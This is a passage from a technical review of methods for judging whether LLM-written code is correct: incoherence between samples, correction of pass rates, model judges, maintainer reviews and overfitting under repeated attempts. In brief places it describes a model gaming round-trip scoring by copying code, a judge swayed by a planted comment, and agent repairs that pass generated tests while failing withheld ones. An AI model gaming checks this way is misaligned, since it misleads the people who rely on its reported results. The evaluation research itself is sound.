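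Generating more programs raises the detection rate, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the rate was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the rate from 54% to 81% with almost no extra computation, though part of that gain may come from new mistakes in the more varied programs. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 increased the rate only from 68% to 74%.

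Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any disagreement, and compared this ranking with the one by pass@1. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace pass@1 for comparing models.

That conclusion depends on counting tasks. If we instead rank the models by their average error and average incoherence, using the figures in the extended version, the correlation is 0.88 on HumanEval but 0.57 on MBPP. Incoherence makes a model look better than it is when the model repeats the same mistakes across programs. On MBPP, Claude 4 Sonnet had lower incoherence than DeepSeek-Coder R1 (4.5% compared with 8.1%) but higher error (26.9% compared with 22.9%).

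### How many comparisons an estimate needs

To estimate incoherence to within *ε* with confidence 1 − *δ*, the evaluator needs at most

⌈ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)⌉

comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up. For an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, this is 738. An evaluator who only wants to rule out an incoherence above *ε* needs ⌈ln *δ* / ln(1 − *ε*)⌉ comparisons without a disagreement. For 1% at 95% confidence, that is 299, the same as the number of clean random tests that rule out a failure rate above 1% for a single program.

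Each comparison in these formulas uses a new pair of programs, so 299 comparisons would take 598 programs. Valentin and colleagues reused ten programs per task to save money. The guarantee then covers only disagreement among those ten, not other programs the model might write. If a model writes B in 5% of its attempts and A in the rest, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will include no B, in which case no number of inputs will reveal the mistake.

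### Correct programs that disagree

Valentin and colleagues state that a method based on incoherence never produces false positives, meaning that it never flags a task on which the model makes no errors. This follows from the theorem, but the theorem assumes that each task has exactly one correct function.

Candidates A and D break that assumption. On `[5, 5]`, A returns `None` and D raises an error, and the specification allows both. Suppose a model writes each of them half the time, and 4% of inputs have fewer than two distinct values. The incoherence is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, which implies an error of at least 0.01. But both programs are correct, so the error is zero. The proof fails here because it counts any output that differs from *f*(*x*) as a mistake.

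The experiments could not have exposed this kind of false alarm, because they used the benchmark's reference solution as *f*. If the reference returned `None`, D would count as wrong, and its disagreement with A would count as a successful detection.

One remedy is to use only inputs for which the specification determines the answer. With lists of at least two distinct values, A and D always agree and the theorem holds again. However, someone has to know which inputs the specification doesn't cover, and mutation can easily produce one, such as an empty list. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, replaced their mutated inputs for this reason. They also excluded six problems that had several valid outputs.

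Another option is to ask the user about the disagreement. Richter and Papadakis describe ClarifyGPT, a system that groups programs by their behaviour and asks for clarification if it finds more than one group. For A and D, it might ask what the function should do with `[5, 5]`, and the answer would determine which program to keep.

Richter and Papadakis simulated such conversations, with a language model playing a user who knew the intended behaviour. On MBPP tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, asking questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original descriptions.

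### Wrong programs that agree

The simulated conversations also ended with more unanimous mistakes. All ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs behaved identically and failed the tests on 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks before any questions, and on 48.7% by the end. The system stops asking once the programs agree, whether or not they are right. Its questions also come from differences between the programs, so if two wrong programs differ only on a special case, it will ask about that case and not about the main mistake they share.

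This happens with ordinary task descriptions too. Richter and Papadakis had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, write ten programs per task. Unanimous failures occurred on at least 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. Some of the MBPP failures are debatable, including the one on the task about a list of numbers and text.

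Generating more programs would reveal some of the hidden alternatives, but the cost rises quickly. Richter and Papadakis calculate that an evaluator would need about 300 programs per task to be 95% confident that the chance of a different behaviour is below 1%. For 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would cost over $391, while ten programs per task would cost $13.

Engineers faced the same problem with programs written by people. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes *N-version programming*, in which people write several versions of a program independently, run them all, and accept the majority's output. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions failed on 1% of inputs, and did so independently, two or more would fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs.

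In 1986, Knight and Leveson experimentally challenged the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later described 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent the faults behind these joint failures.

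Writing programs independently is therefore not enough to make them fail independently. When a model writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, each program fails on a random input with probability 0.03. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0009. But both programs are B with probability 0.09, and they then fail together on 10% of inputs, which gives 0.009, ten times as much. These shared failures are what incoherence misses. If wrong programs all give the same wrong output, then

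incoherence = 2 × (error − shared failures) = 2 × (0.03 − 0.009) = 0.042

Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs from 12 models failed the same tests. The models wrote solutions to 224 competition problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt, and the researchers kept only programs that passed three basic tests. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For two programs that each fail two of ten tests, the expected number is 0.4.

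The researchers subtracted this expected number from the observed one and divided by the standard deviation. A score of 0 therefore means that two programs shared as many failures as expected if they failed independently. Two programs that fail the same two tests out of ten score 3.0. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected under independence.

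These scores don't directly measure how often comparing outputs would miss a mistake. Two programs can fail the same test with different wrong answers, and comparing their outputs would still reveal a mistake. Some tests are also harder than others, which makes failures coincide even when the mistakes are unrelated.

Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. On one problem, which depends on how values are arranged in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored the arrangement.

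Using different models reduces the overlap between failures. When Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes among three programs, groups from at least two models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. Mixing prompt styles made little difference (44% with mixed styles, 41% with one), so an evaluator looking for disagreements would probably do better to add a second model than to reword the prompt.

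With two models, the proof still works, but the limit becomes the sum of their errors. If one model always writes program A and the other always writes program B, the programs disagree on the 10% of inputs that expose B's mistake. The disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. Comparing only the second model's programs would never expose the mistake, because they would all be B.

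### Grouping programs by behaviour

Incoherence can flag a task as doubtful, but someone who wants to use the code still has to choose a program. A common approach is to group the programs that behave alike and pick one from the largest group, as AlphaCode did for competition problems. This selects A if the model writes A 70% of the time and B if the shares are reversed, so it works when the most common behaviour is right.

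Grouping by sampled inputs can also put programs that behave differently in the same group. A and B rarely differ on lists of three numbers from 1 to 1,000, so a few hundred random lists might not separate them. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) instead uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with a symbol in place of the input and records the conditions under which it takes each path. In candidate A, for example, the path depends on whether the list has more than one distinct value. A tool can then search directly for an input on which two programs behave differently.

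Sharma and David generated five programs per problem and grouped those between which the tool found no difference. They measured uncertainty by adding up −log(share) over the groups, where a group's share is the total probability of its programs. The score is 0 when all five programs are in one group. In one version, they took the probabilities from the model and adjusted them for program length, and in another they gave all five programs equal probability.

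The formula oddly treats a more even split among the programs as less uncertain. With equal weights and base-10 logarithms, a four-to-one split scores 0.80 and a three-to-two split scores 0.62. The usual definition of entropy, which multiplies each term by the group's share, would reverse the order.

On LiveCodeBench problems, the correlation between this uncertainty and the share of tests that GPT-3.5's top-ranked program passed was between −0.47 and −0.56, depending on the difficulty and the version of the method. For CodeGen, a smaller model, it was −0.24 to −0.31. The probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to its own program correlated much more weakly with the share of tests passed, at 0.09 to 0.17. Weighting the programs equally worked almost as well as weighting them by the model's probabilities, so the useful information came mainly from the grouping. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan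 and colleagues, 2026) later also tried to predict correctness from uncertainty.

Sharma and David also used the score to decide when to withhold GPT-3.5's answer. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests, and they removed some incorrect programs to balance the sample. The decision was right for 78–81% of the remaining programs, while 18–20% were correct but withheld.

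Incorrect programs that the method accepted reportedly made up only 0.01% of the total, but this cannot be right as a percentage, since even one among all 831 problems would be 0.12%. The other published figures add up to about 98–99%, so the rate is probably 1–2%. That would still be low, though keeping it low means rejecting many correct programs.

The method's main weakness is its time limit. If the tool finds no difference between two programs within ten seconds, it puts them in the same group. Programs that are hard to analyse can therefore appear to agree, which lowers the measured uncertainty where mistakes may be hardest to find. The error can also spread, because the method merges groups that share a member. If the tool correctly separates programs A and B but runs out of time comparing each of them with a third, more complicated program, all three end up in one group.

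### Turning code into a description and back

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, compare a model's program with existing code instead of with the model's other attempts. They show the model a piece of code and ask for a description of at most 128 characters. They then remove the code and ask the model to write it again from the description. *Round-trip correctness* is the average score of the rewritten programs on some measure of equivalence to the original. For writing new code, the score is 1 if the rewritten program passes all the original's tests and 0 otherwise.

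The measure doesn't require written task descriptions, so evaluators can use almost any software that already has tests. Allamanis and colleagues collected 77 open-source Python projects for this purpose. To check the measure, they also applied it to seven models on HumanEval and on ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks. Its correlation with pass@1 was 0.96 on both benchmarks, and the rank correlation was 0.90 on HumanEval and 0.81 on ARCADE.

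Round-trip correctness and pass@1 scores are not interchangeable. DeepSeekCoder-33B had a pass@1 of 75.6% on HumanEval but a round-trip correctness of 40.2%. One reason is that HumanEval's descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which the model's short descriptions usually lack. A model that writes good code but poor descriptions will also have low round-trip correctness, because the measure combines both skills.

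Sometimes the surrounding code makes the missing piece obvious, and the description adds nothing. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the second step with a comment containing only an instruction to implement the code, and subtracted the resulting score from the original score. The real description improved the score by 30.4 percentage points for DeepSeekCoder-33B, but made almost no difference (−0.2) for PaLM 2-S, the weakest model.

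A model could also inflate its score by copying the code into the description. The 128-character limit prevents this for longer code, but the whole body of candidate B, `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, is only 21 characters long. Allamanis and colleagues consider such copying unlikely unless someone trains a model to maximise the score.

Round-trip correctness measures how well a model preserves the behaviour of the code it starts from, and that code may be wrong. If an evaluator started with candidate B, the model might accurately describe it as "sort the list and return the second-to-last item" and then write B again. The round trip would be perfect even though B is wrong.

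## Correcting the score with reviewed samples

A pass rate counts wrong programs that the tests missed and leaves out correct ones that they rejected. If the evaluator knows how often the tests make each kind of mistake, arithmetic can undo both. The programs that pass are the correct ones the tests accept plus the wrong ones they accept:

*p* = *q*(1 − β) + (1 − *q*)α

Solving for the true success rate gives

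*q* = (*p* − α) / (1 − α − β)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the verdicts of language models.

Suppose that 80% of a model's programs pass, and that the tests accept 30% of wrong programs and reject 5% of correct ones. Then *q*, the share of programs that are correct, is 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. Of 1,000 programs, about 769 are correct, of which 731 pass, and 231 are wrong, of which 69 pass. So about 91% of the 800 passing programs are correct.

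A second model has a pass rate of only 78%, but its mistakes are easier to catch, so α is 0.10 instead of 0.30. With β still at 0.05, *q* = 0.68/0.85 = 0.80. The second model writes more correct programs than the first, although fewer of its programs pass.

Lee and colleagues show that the pass rate overstates *q* when *q* is below α/(α + β) and understates it when *q* is above that threshold. The threshold is 86% for the first model and 67% for the second, so the pass rate overstates the first model's *q* and understates the second's. If both models had the same α and β, the better model would have the higher pass rate, apart from chance, as long as α + β is less than 1.

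The formula also reconciles the three scores for candidates A to D. The original two tests gave a pass rate of 3/4, with α = 1/2 and β = 0, which the formula corrects to (3/4 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/2. The suite that expects `None` for `[5, 5]` gave 1/4, with α = 0 and β = 1/2, which also becomes 1/2. These results are exact only because α and β come from the same four programs, which someone had already judged.

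### Where the error rates come from

Test results alone are not enough to estimate α and β. A pass rate of 80% could occur because every program is correct and the tests reject 20% of them, or because every program is wrong and the tests accept 80% of them. The pass rate depends on α, β and the share of programs that are correct, all of which are unknown, so somebody has to judge a sample of programs without relying on the tests.

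The sample must include programs that failed the tests. Reviewing only the passing ones would give the 91% for the first model, but not α or β. The 91% also would not apply to other models. With the same tests and error rates, if a model is right 40% of the time, only 68% of its passing programs would be correct.

A check's error rates carry over only if its verdict depends solely on whether the program is correct. In practice, the verdict often also depends on the kind of program. PATCH-SIM filters patches on the assumption that a good patch changes the program's behaviour less on tests that already passed than on tests that failed. Wu and colleagues collected results for it on three sets of patches.

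| Patches | Correct patches rejected (β) | Wrong patches accepted (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated patches in the original study | 0 of 29 | 48 of 110 (44%) |
| Developers' own patches in the same study | 16 of 194 (8%) | – |
| A later set of generated patches | 3 of 10 | 283 of 493 (57%) |

The groups of 29 and ten are small, but an evaluator who took β = 0 from the first row would have been wrong about the second. How often model-written tests miss bugs also depends on the code being tested. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that such tests missed bugs much more often in human-written code than in model-written code.

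Applying one model's error rates to another can be worse than not correcting at all. If the evaluator measured α = 0.30 on the first model and reused it for the second, the second model's estimate would be 0.48/0.65, or 0.74. The first model's apparent lead would then grow from two percentage points in the uncorrected scores to three, when it is really three points behind.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data, though not for code. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Based on its raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

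The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, defined as 1 − α − β, is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. It was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, any error in α or β has a large effect on the result. A different correction, which used reviewed answers from each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true difference.

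### How many programs to review

The usefulness of a reviewed sample depends on how the evaluator combines it with the test results. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 200 randomly drawn programs from the first model, and the evaluator knows the pass rate precisely from a much larger number of programs. The evaluator could ignore the tests and report the share of the 200 that is correct, or use the 200 to estimate α and β for the formula.

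A third method averages the share of correct programs among those that passed and the share among those that failed, weighted by the fractions that passed and failed. For the first model, these shares are 91.3% and 19.2%, so *q* = 0.80 × 0.913 + 0.20 × 0.192, which is again 0.77.

| Method | Approximate 95% interval around 77% |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' verdicts alone | ±5.8 points |
| α and β in the correction formula | ±6.2 points |
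| Shares of correct programs among passes and failures | ±4.3 points |

The correction formula does slightly worse here than ignoring the test results. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if α and β are equal, it does better only when both are below about 15%, and that it helps most when about half of the programs are correct. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

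The third method is more precise because it also uses how many of the 200 programs were correct. It works only if the sample comes from the programs the evaluator wants to score, since both shares change with the success rate. The formula is more useful when the reviewed programs come from an earlier batch with a different success rate, provided the tests' error rates haven't changed.

### Several checks and no reviewer

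In theory, three imperfect checks can replace the reviewer if their mistakes are independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) states the condition that, among correct programs and separately among wrong ones, one check's result must not help predict another's.

Three checks produce eight possible combinations of pass and fail. The shares of these combinations add up to 1, so the evaluator observes seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely *q* and each check's α and β. Two checks would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

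Let *J*₁, *J*₂ and *J*₃ be the checks' values of 1 − α − β. Let *c*₁₂ be the covariance of the first two checks, which is the share of programs that pass both minus the product of their pass rates. Let *t* be the corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of all three checks' deviations from their pass rates. If the mistakes are independent,

```
c12 = q(1−q) · J1 · J2        (and likewise c13 and c23)
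t   = q(1−q)(1−2q) · J1 · J2 · J3

t² / (c12 · c13 · c23) = (1−2q)² / ( q(1−q) )
```

The left side of the last line can be calculated from the observed results. If it equals 2.25, for example, *q* is either 0.8 or 0.2. If every check is better than guessing, a negative *t* means that *q* is above one half, so *q* would be 0.8 in this example. The evaluator can then calculate each *J* and use it to find each α and β. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) bases its method on the same covariances.

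The calculation is badly wrong if the checks all miss the same errors. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, 20% crash, and 20% are like candidate B. The evaluator has two test suites and a model judge, none of which catches errors with repeated values. All three then accept the same 80% of the programs and reject the rest. The formulas give *q* = 0.80 and an error rate of zero for every check, but *q* is actually 0.60 and each check accepts half of the wrong programs. Checking more programs would not help, because both sets of values predict the same results.

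Medical researchers face this problem when no definitive test for a disease exists. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that tests are not independent when they rely on the same biological principle. Allowing for this dependence adds more unknowns than the data can determine, so a unique answer requires further assumptions.

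Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items in a language task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated ones are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

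which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

Using different models as judges reduces the correlation between their errors but does not remove it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of the same judge that differed only in their training seed, and it still averaged 0.24 across different models. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

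### What maintainers accept

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, are an obvious choice of outside reviewer. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, so they mainly reviewed patches that had passed.

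The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it.

METR's adjustment applies the correction formula to the maintainers, with β = 0.32 and α = 0. It assumes that they wrongly rejected 32% of acceptable patches and never accepted a bad one. Both figures are uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval for the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Replacing 68% with the ends of that interval would put the gap between roughly 15 and 30 points.

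Assuming that α is zero is probably too generous to maintainers in general. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that nine of 30 changes by coding agents merged as performance improvements brought no significant gain or made the program slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects.

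METR's maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected: it did not solve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. According to The Decoder, many rejections were for basic functional errors. But maintainers can also reject correct code. They could reject candidate A because it has no documentation, even though it returns the right answer for every list. The 24-point gap is therefore not an estimate of how many test-passing patches are wrong.

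A smaller study that METR published in August 2025 separates the two more clearly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects, and METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches. Four of these had passed the developers' tests, but none was ready to merge. Only one had a fault in its core functionality, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had inadequate documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch acceptable.

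The March study also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's audits, which found many overly strict tests.

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches, since they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. The study covers one benchmark and one agent set-up, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test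 scores, but regards this as weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

Other reviewers also disagree with each other. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements for each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%). Reviewers may also be unable to decide, as happened with most of the PatchDiff cases that Wang and colleagues inspected.

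A small share of mistaken reviews can badly distort α. Suppose 800 of the second model's 1,000 programs are correct and 200 are wrong, and the tests accept 760 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. If reviewers label 5% of the correct programs as wrong, they add 40 programs to the "wrong" group, and 38 of those pass the tests. The evaluator would then estimate α as 58/240, or 24%, instead of 10%. The effect is largest for good models, because they produce few wrong programs and the mislabelled ones therefore make up a larger share of the group.

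### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review far more code than a person can. In *reference-free* judging, the model reads the specification and the program and gives a verdict, without a reference solution or test results.

Early model judges had trouble with mistakes that were not obvious. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected wrong programs that looked plausible. On HumanEval, for example, each had to pass at least 10% of the EvalPlus tests. They mixed these with an equal number of correct programs and asked models to tell them apart. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and tended to call wrong programs correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not have this bias. The judges spotted other models' mistakes about as well as their own, so using a different model as the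 judge would not have avoided the problem.

In *CODE-DITING*, Yang and colleagues tested judges on 2,952 programs that four small coding models had written for three benchmarks. They also trained their own seven-billion-parameter judge on 17,000 examples with reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their judge evaluates each program seven times and takes the majority verdict. The table shows how often the main judges were right, with the score for always giving the more common answer as a baseline.

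| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 75.0% | 65.9% | 59.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 80.7% | 70.6% | 79.5% |
| CODE-DITING 7B | 88.3% | 80.6% | 72.9% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 82.8% | 74.8% | 83.4% |

The judges did worst on BigCodeBench, whose tasks most resemble everyday programming. Taking the majority of seven verdicts also helped less than it would if the verdicts were independent. Yang and colleagues' small base model was right 73.7% of the time before the extra training. At that accuracy, the majority of seven independent verdicts would be right 92% of the time. The judge reached only 80.6% even with both the extra training and seven verdicts, which suggests that it often repeats the same mistake.

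These accuracies cannot give independent values of α and β for the tests, because tests also provided most of the answers treated as correct. Three of the researchers reviewed programs that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests but failed the enlarged suites. For the other programs, a judge would have been marked wrong for correctly rejecting one that the tests had wrongly accepted. Erfanian and colleagues warn of a similar effect in the first round of DELULU, before they had run the code to confirm their labels.

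Newer models should make better judges, but an evaluator would still have to measure their error rates, which depend on the prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models as judges and found that they often rejected correct code. More elaborate prompts, such as those asking for an explanation, made this worse. With such a prompt, one judge accepted no wrong programs on HumanEval and MBPP but rejected more of the correct ones. Error rates measured with one prompt would therefore give the wrong correction for scores obtained with another.

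Irrelevant text in the program can also change the verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a program meant to count the prime numbers up to 300. It rejects any number divisible by 1, which rules out every prime. The judge correctly rejected the program, but accepted it after the researchers added a comment saying that a code expert had written it. Yang and colleagues removed all comments before judging, which prevents this particular mistake.

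The probability that a model assigns to a program's text can also be used as a score, instead of asking the model for a verdict. This *log-probability* score sums the log probabilities of the program's tokens, given the task. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. Judges, especially larger ones, did well on programs that models had written, but failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies broken by one very small change. Log-probability did worse on the model-written programs but consistently scored the correct solution higher than its altered copy.

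The difference probably arises because a solution and its altered copy have almost the same length and style, so the change itself determines which scores higher. Two unrelated programs differ in many ways that affect the score but not correctness. An evaluator most needs a reference-free method when they have a single new program and no correct version to compare it with. Log-probability is least helpful in this case, because the evaluator would have to choose a cut-off for the score.

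### What an evaluation should report

Readers need to know how the evaluator obtained a pass rate to correct it or decide how far to trust it. Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patch correctness and proposed an *evidence profile* with five parts. The last column of the table shows this profile for candidates A to D, assuming that the evaluator wrote the two original tests by hand and did not show them to the model.

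| Part of the profile | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests and when, and whether the model saw them or their results | The evaluator wrote two tests, and the model saw neither |
| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests cover | Two lists of three numbers, with no repeated values |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected outputs come from, and whether the same model or prompt produced the code | The evaluator worked out both answers by hand |
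| Execution integrity | Software versions, skipped tests, errors and time-outs | All eight runs started, and C's two stopped with an error |
| Label adjudication | How reviewers decided what is correct, and where they disagreed or were unsure | B is wrong on `[5, 5, 3]`, and D depends on a case the specification leaves open |

The profile is descriptive and does not give a score. A carefully run test suite can still have a narrow scope, and Wu and colleagues stress that strength in one part of the profile does not make up for weakness in another. They have not yet measured whether two people would fill in the profile the same way, or whether using it leads to better decisions.

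They also recommend reporting how many wrong programs the check rejected, how many correct ones it kept, and how many the reviewers could not classify, instead of a single accuracy figure. A check that rejects nearly everything can have high accuracy if most programs are wrong, even though it discards the few correct ones. Fiedler adds that evaluators comparing models should report α, β and J separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

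Wu and colleagues want uncertain cases reported as uncertain, because counting them as correct or wrong without saying so can change the score. If reviewers could not agree on candidate D, the evaluator would report one correct program, two wrong ones and one undecided. The true success rate would then be either 1/4 or 2/4.

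## What happens when code is selected or trained to pass

Suppose a model cannot solve a task, but 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. A single program will probably fail, but a developer who keeps asking until one passes has a 92% chance of accepting a wrong program within 50 attempts (1 − 0.95^50). The false acceptance rate α is still 5% for each attempt, but it understates the chance that the developer ends up using a wrong program.

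### More attempts against weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no number of extra attempts can make up for weak tests. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but on any one task, a program that passes on the 50th attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, later gave an exact formula. If a share *p* of the programs for a task pass, and a share *r* of the passing ones are correct, then *N* attempts lead to a correct program with probability

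*r* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the probability of success never exceeds *r*.

Across many tasks, extra attempts can increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, and half of the model's programs are correct on 50 of them but none are on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and the developer keeps the first program that passes.

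| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a correct program | Tasks with a wrong program that passed | Tasks where nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| 5 | 46 | 14 | 40 |
| 20 | 48 | 34 | 18 |

After five attempts, the model has solved nearly all the tasks it can solve, and most of the programs that pass the tests after that are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, five attempts are better than one or 20.

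Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They selected programs with the original HumanEval tests and judged them with the larger EvalPlus suite. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. The share of wrong programs rose much faster with extra attempts for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

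They also found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models would be less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt. Much of the gap came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Some of the "wrong" programs resemble candidate D. On one HumanEval task, for example, the programs raised an error when given an empty list, but the larger test suite expected them to return an empty list.

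In Iyengar's figures for HumanEval, α (the share of wrong programs that pass the tests) rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. An α measured on an old model is therefore likely to be too low for a better one. Iyengar's figures are compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share can fall even as α rises. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and that a weaker model with an α of 1.5% is right 10% of the time and a stronger one with an α of 31% is right 90% of the time. About 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the stronger model's.

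Imperfect tests do little harm if they rarely accept wrong programs and there are only a few attempts. Iyengar proved that they lower the chance of success by at most *N* × α, where *N* is the number of attempts and α is the rate at which the tests accept wrong programs. This loss is relative to tests that accept no wrong programs and reject the same share of correct ones. With five attempts and an α of 1%, it is at most five percentage points.

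False rejection can matter more when an agent has only one attempt. Iyengar considered a language model that judged an agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt, discarding every patch the model rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after a correct patch was discarded. A strict cut-off became worthwhile once the agent had about four attempts.

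Older repair tools had the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Long and Rinard of two such tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The tools found fewer correct repairs when they searched a larger set of possible patches, because they stopped at an early patch that passed.

### Repairing code until it passes

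Agents can usually read a failing test and change the code instead of just trying again. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such revision on the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test based on the issue. If the patch failed the test, a model could revise either the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own tests, which they had withheld from the model.

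| Patches | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before repair | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Added by repair | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after repair | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before repair | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| Added by repair | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| GPT-4o, after repair | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

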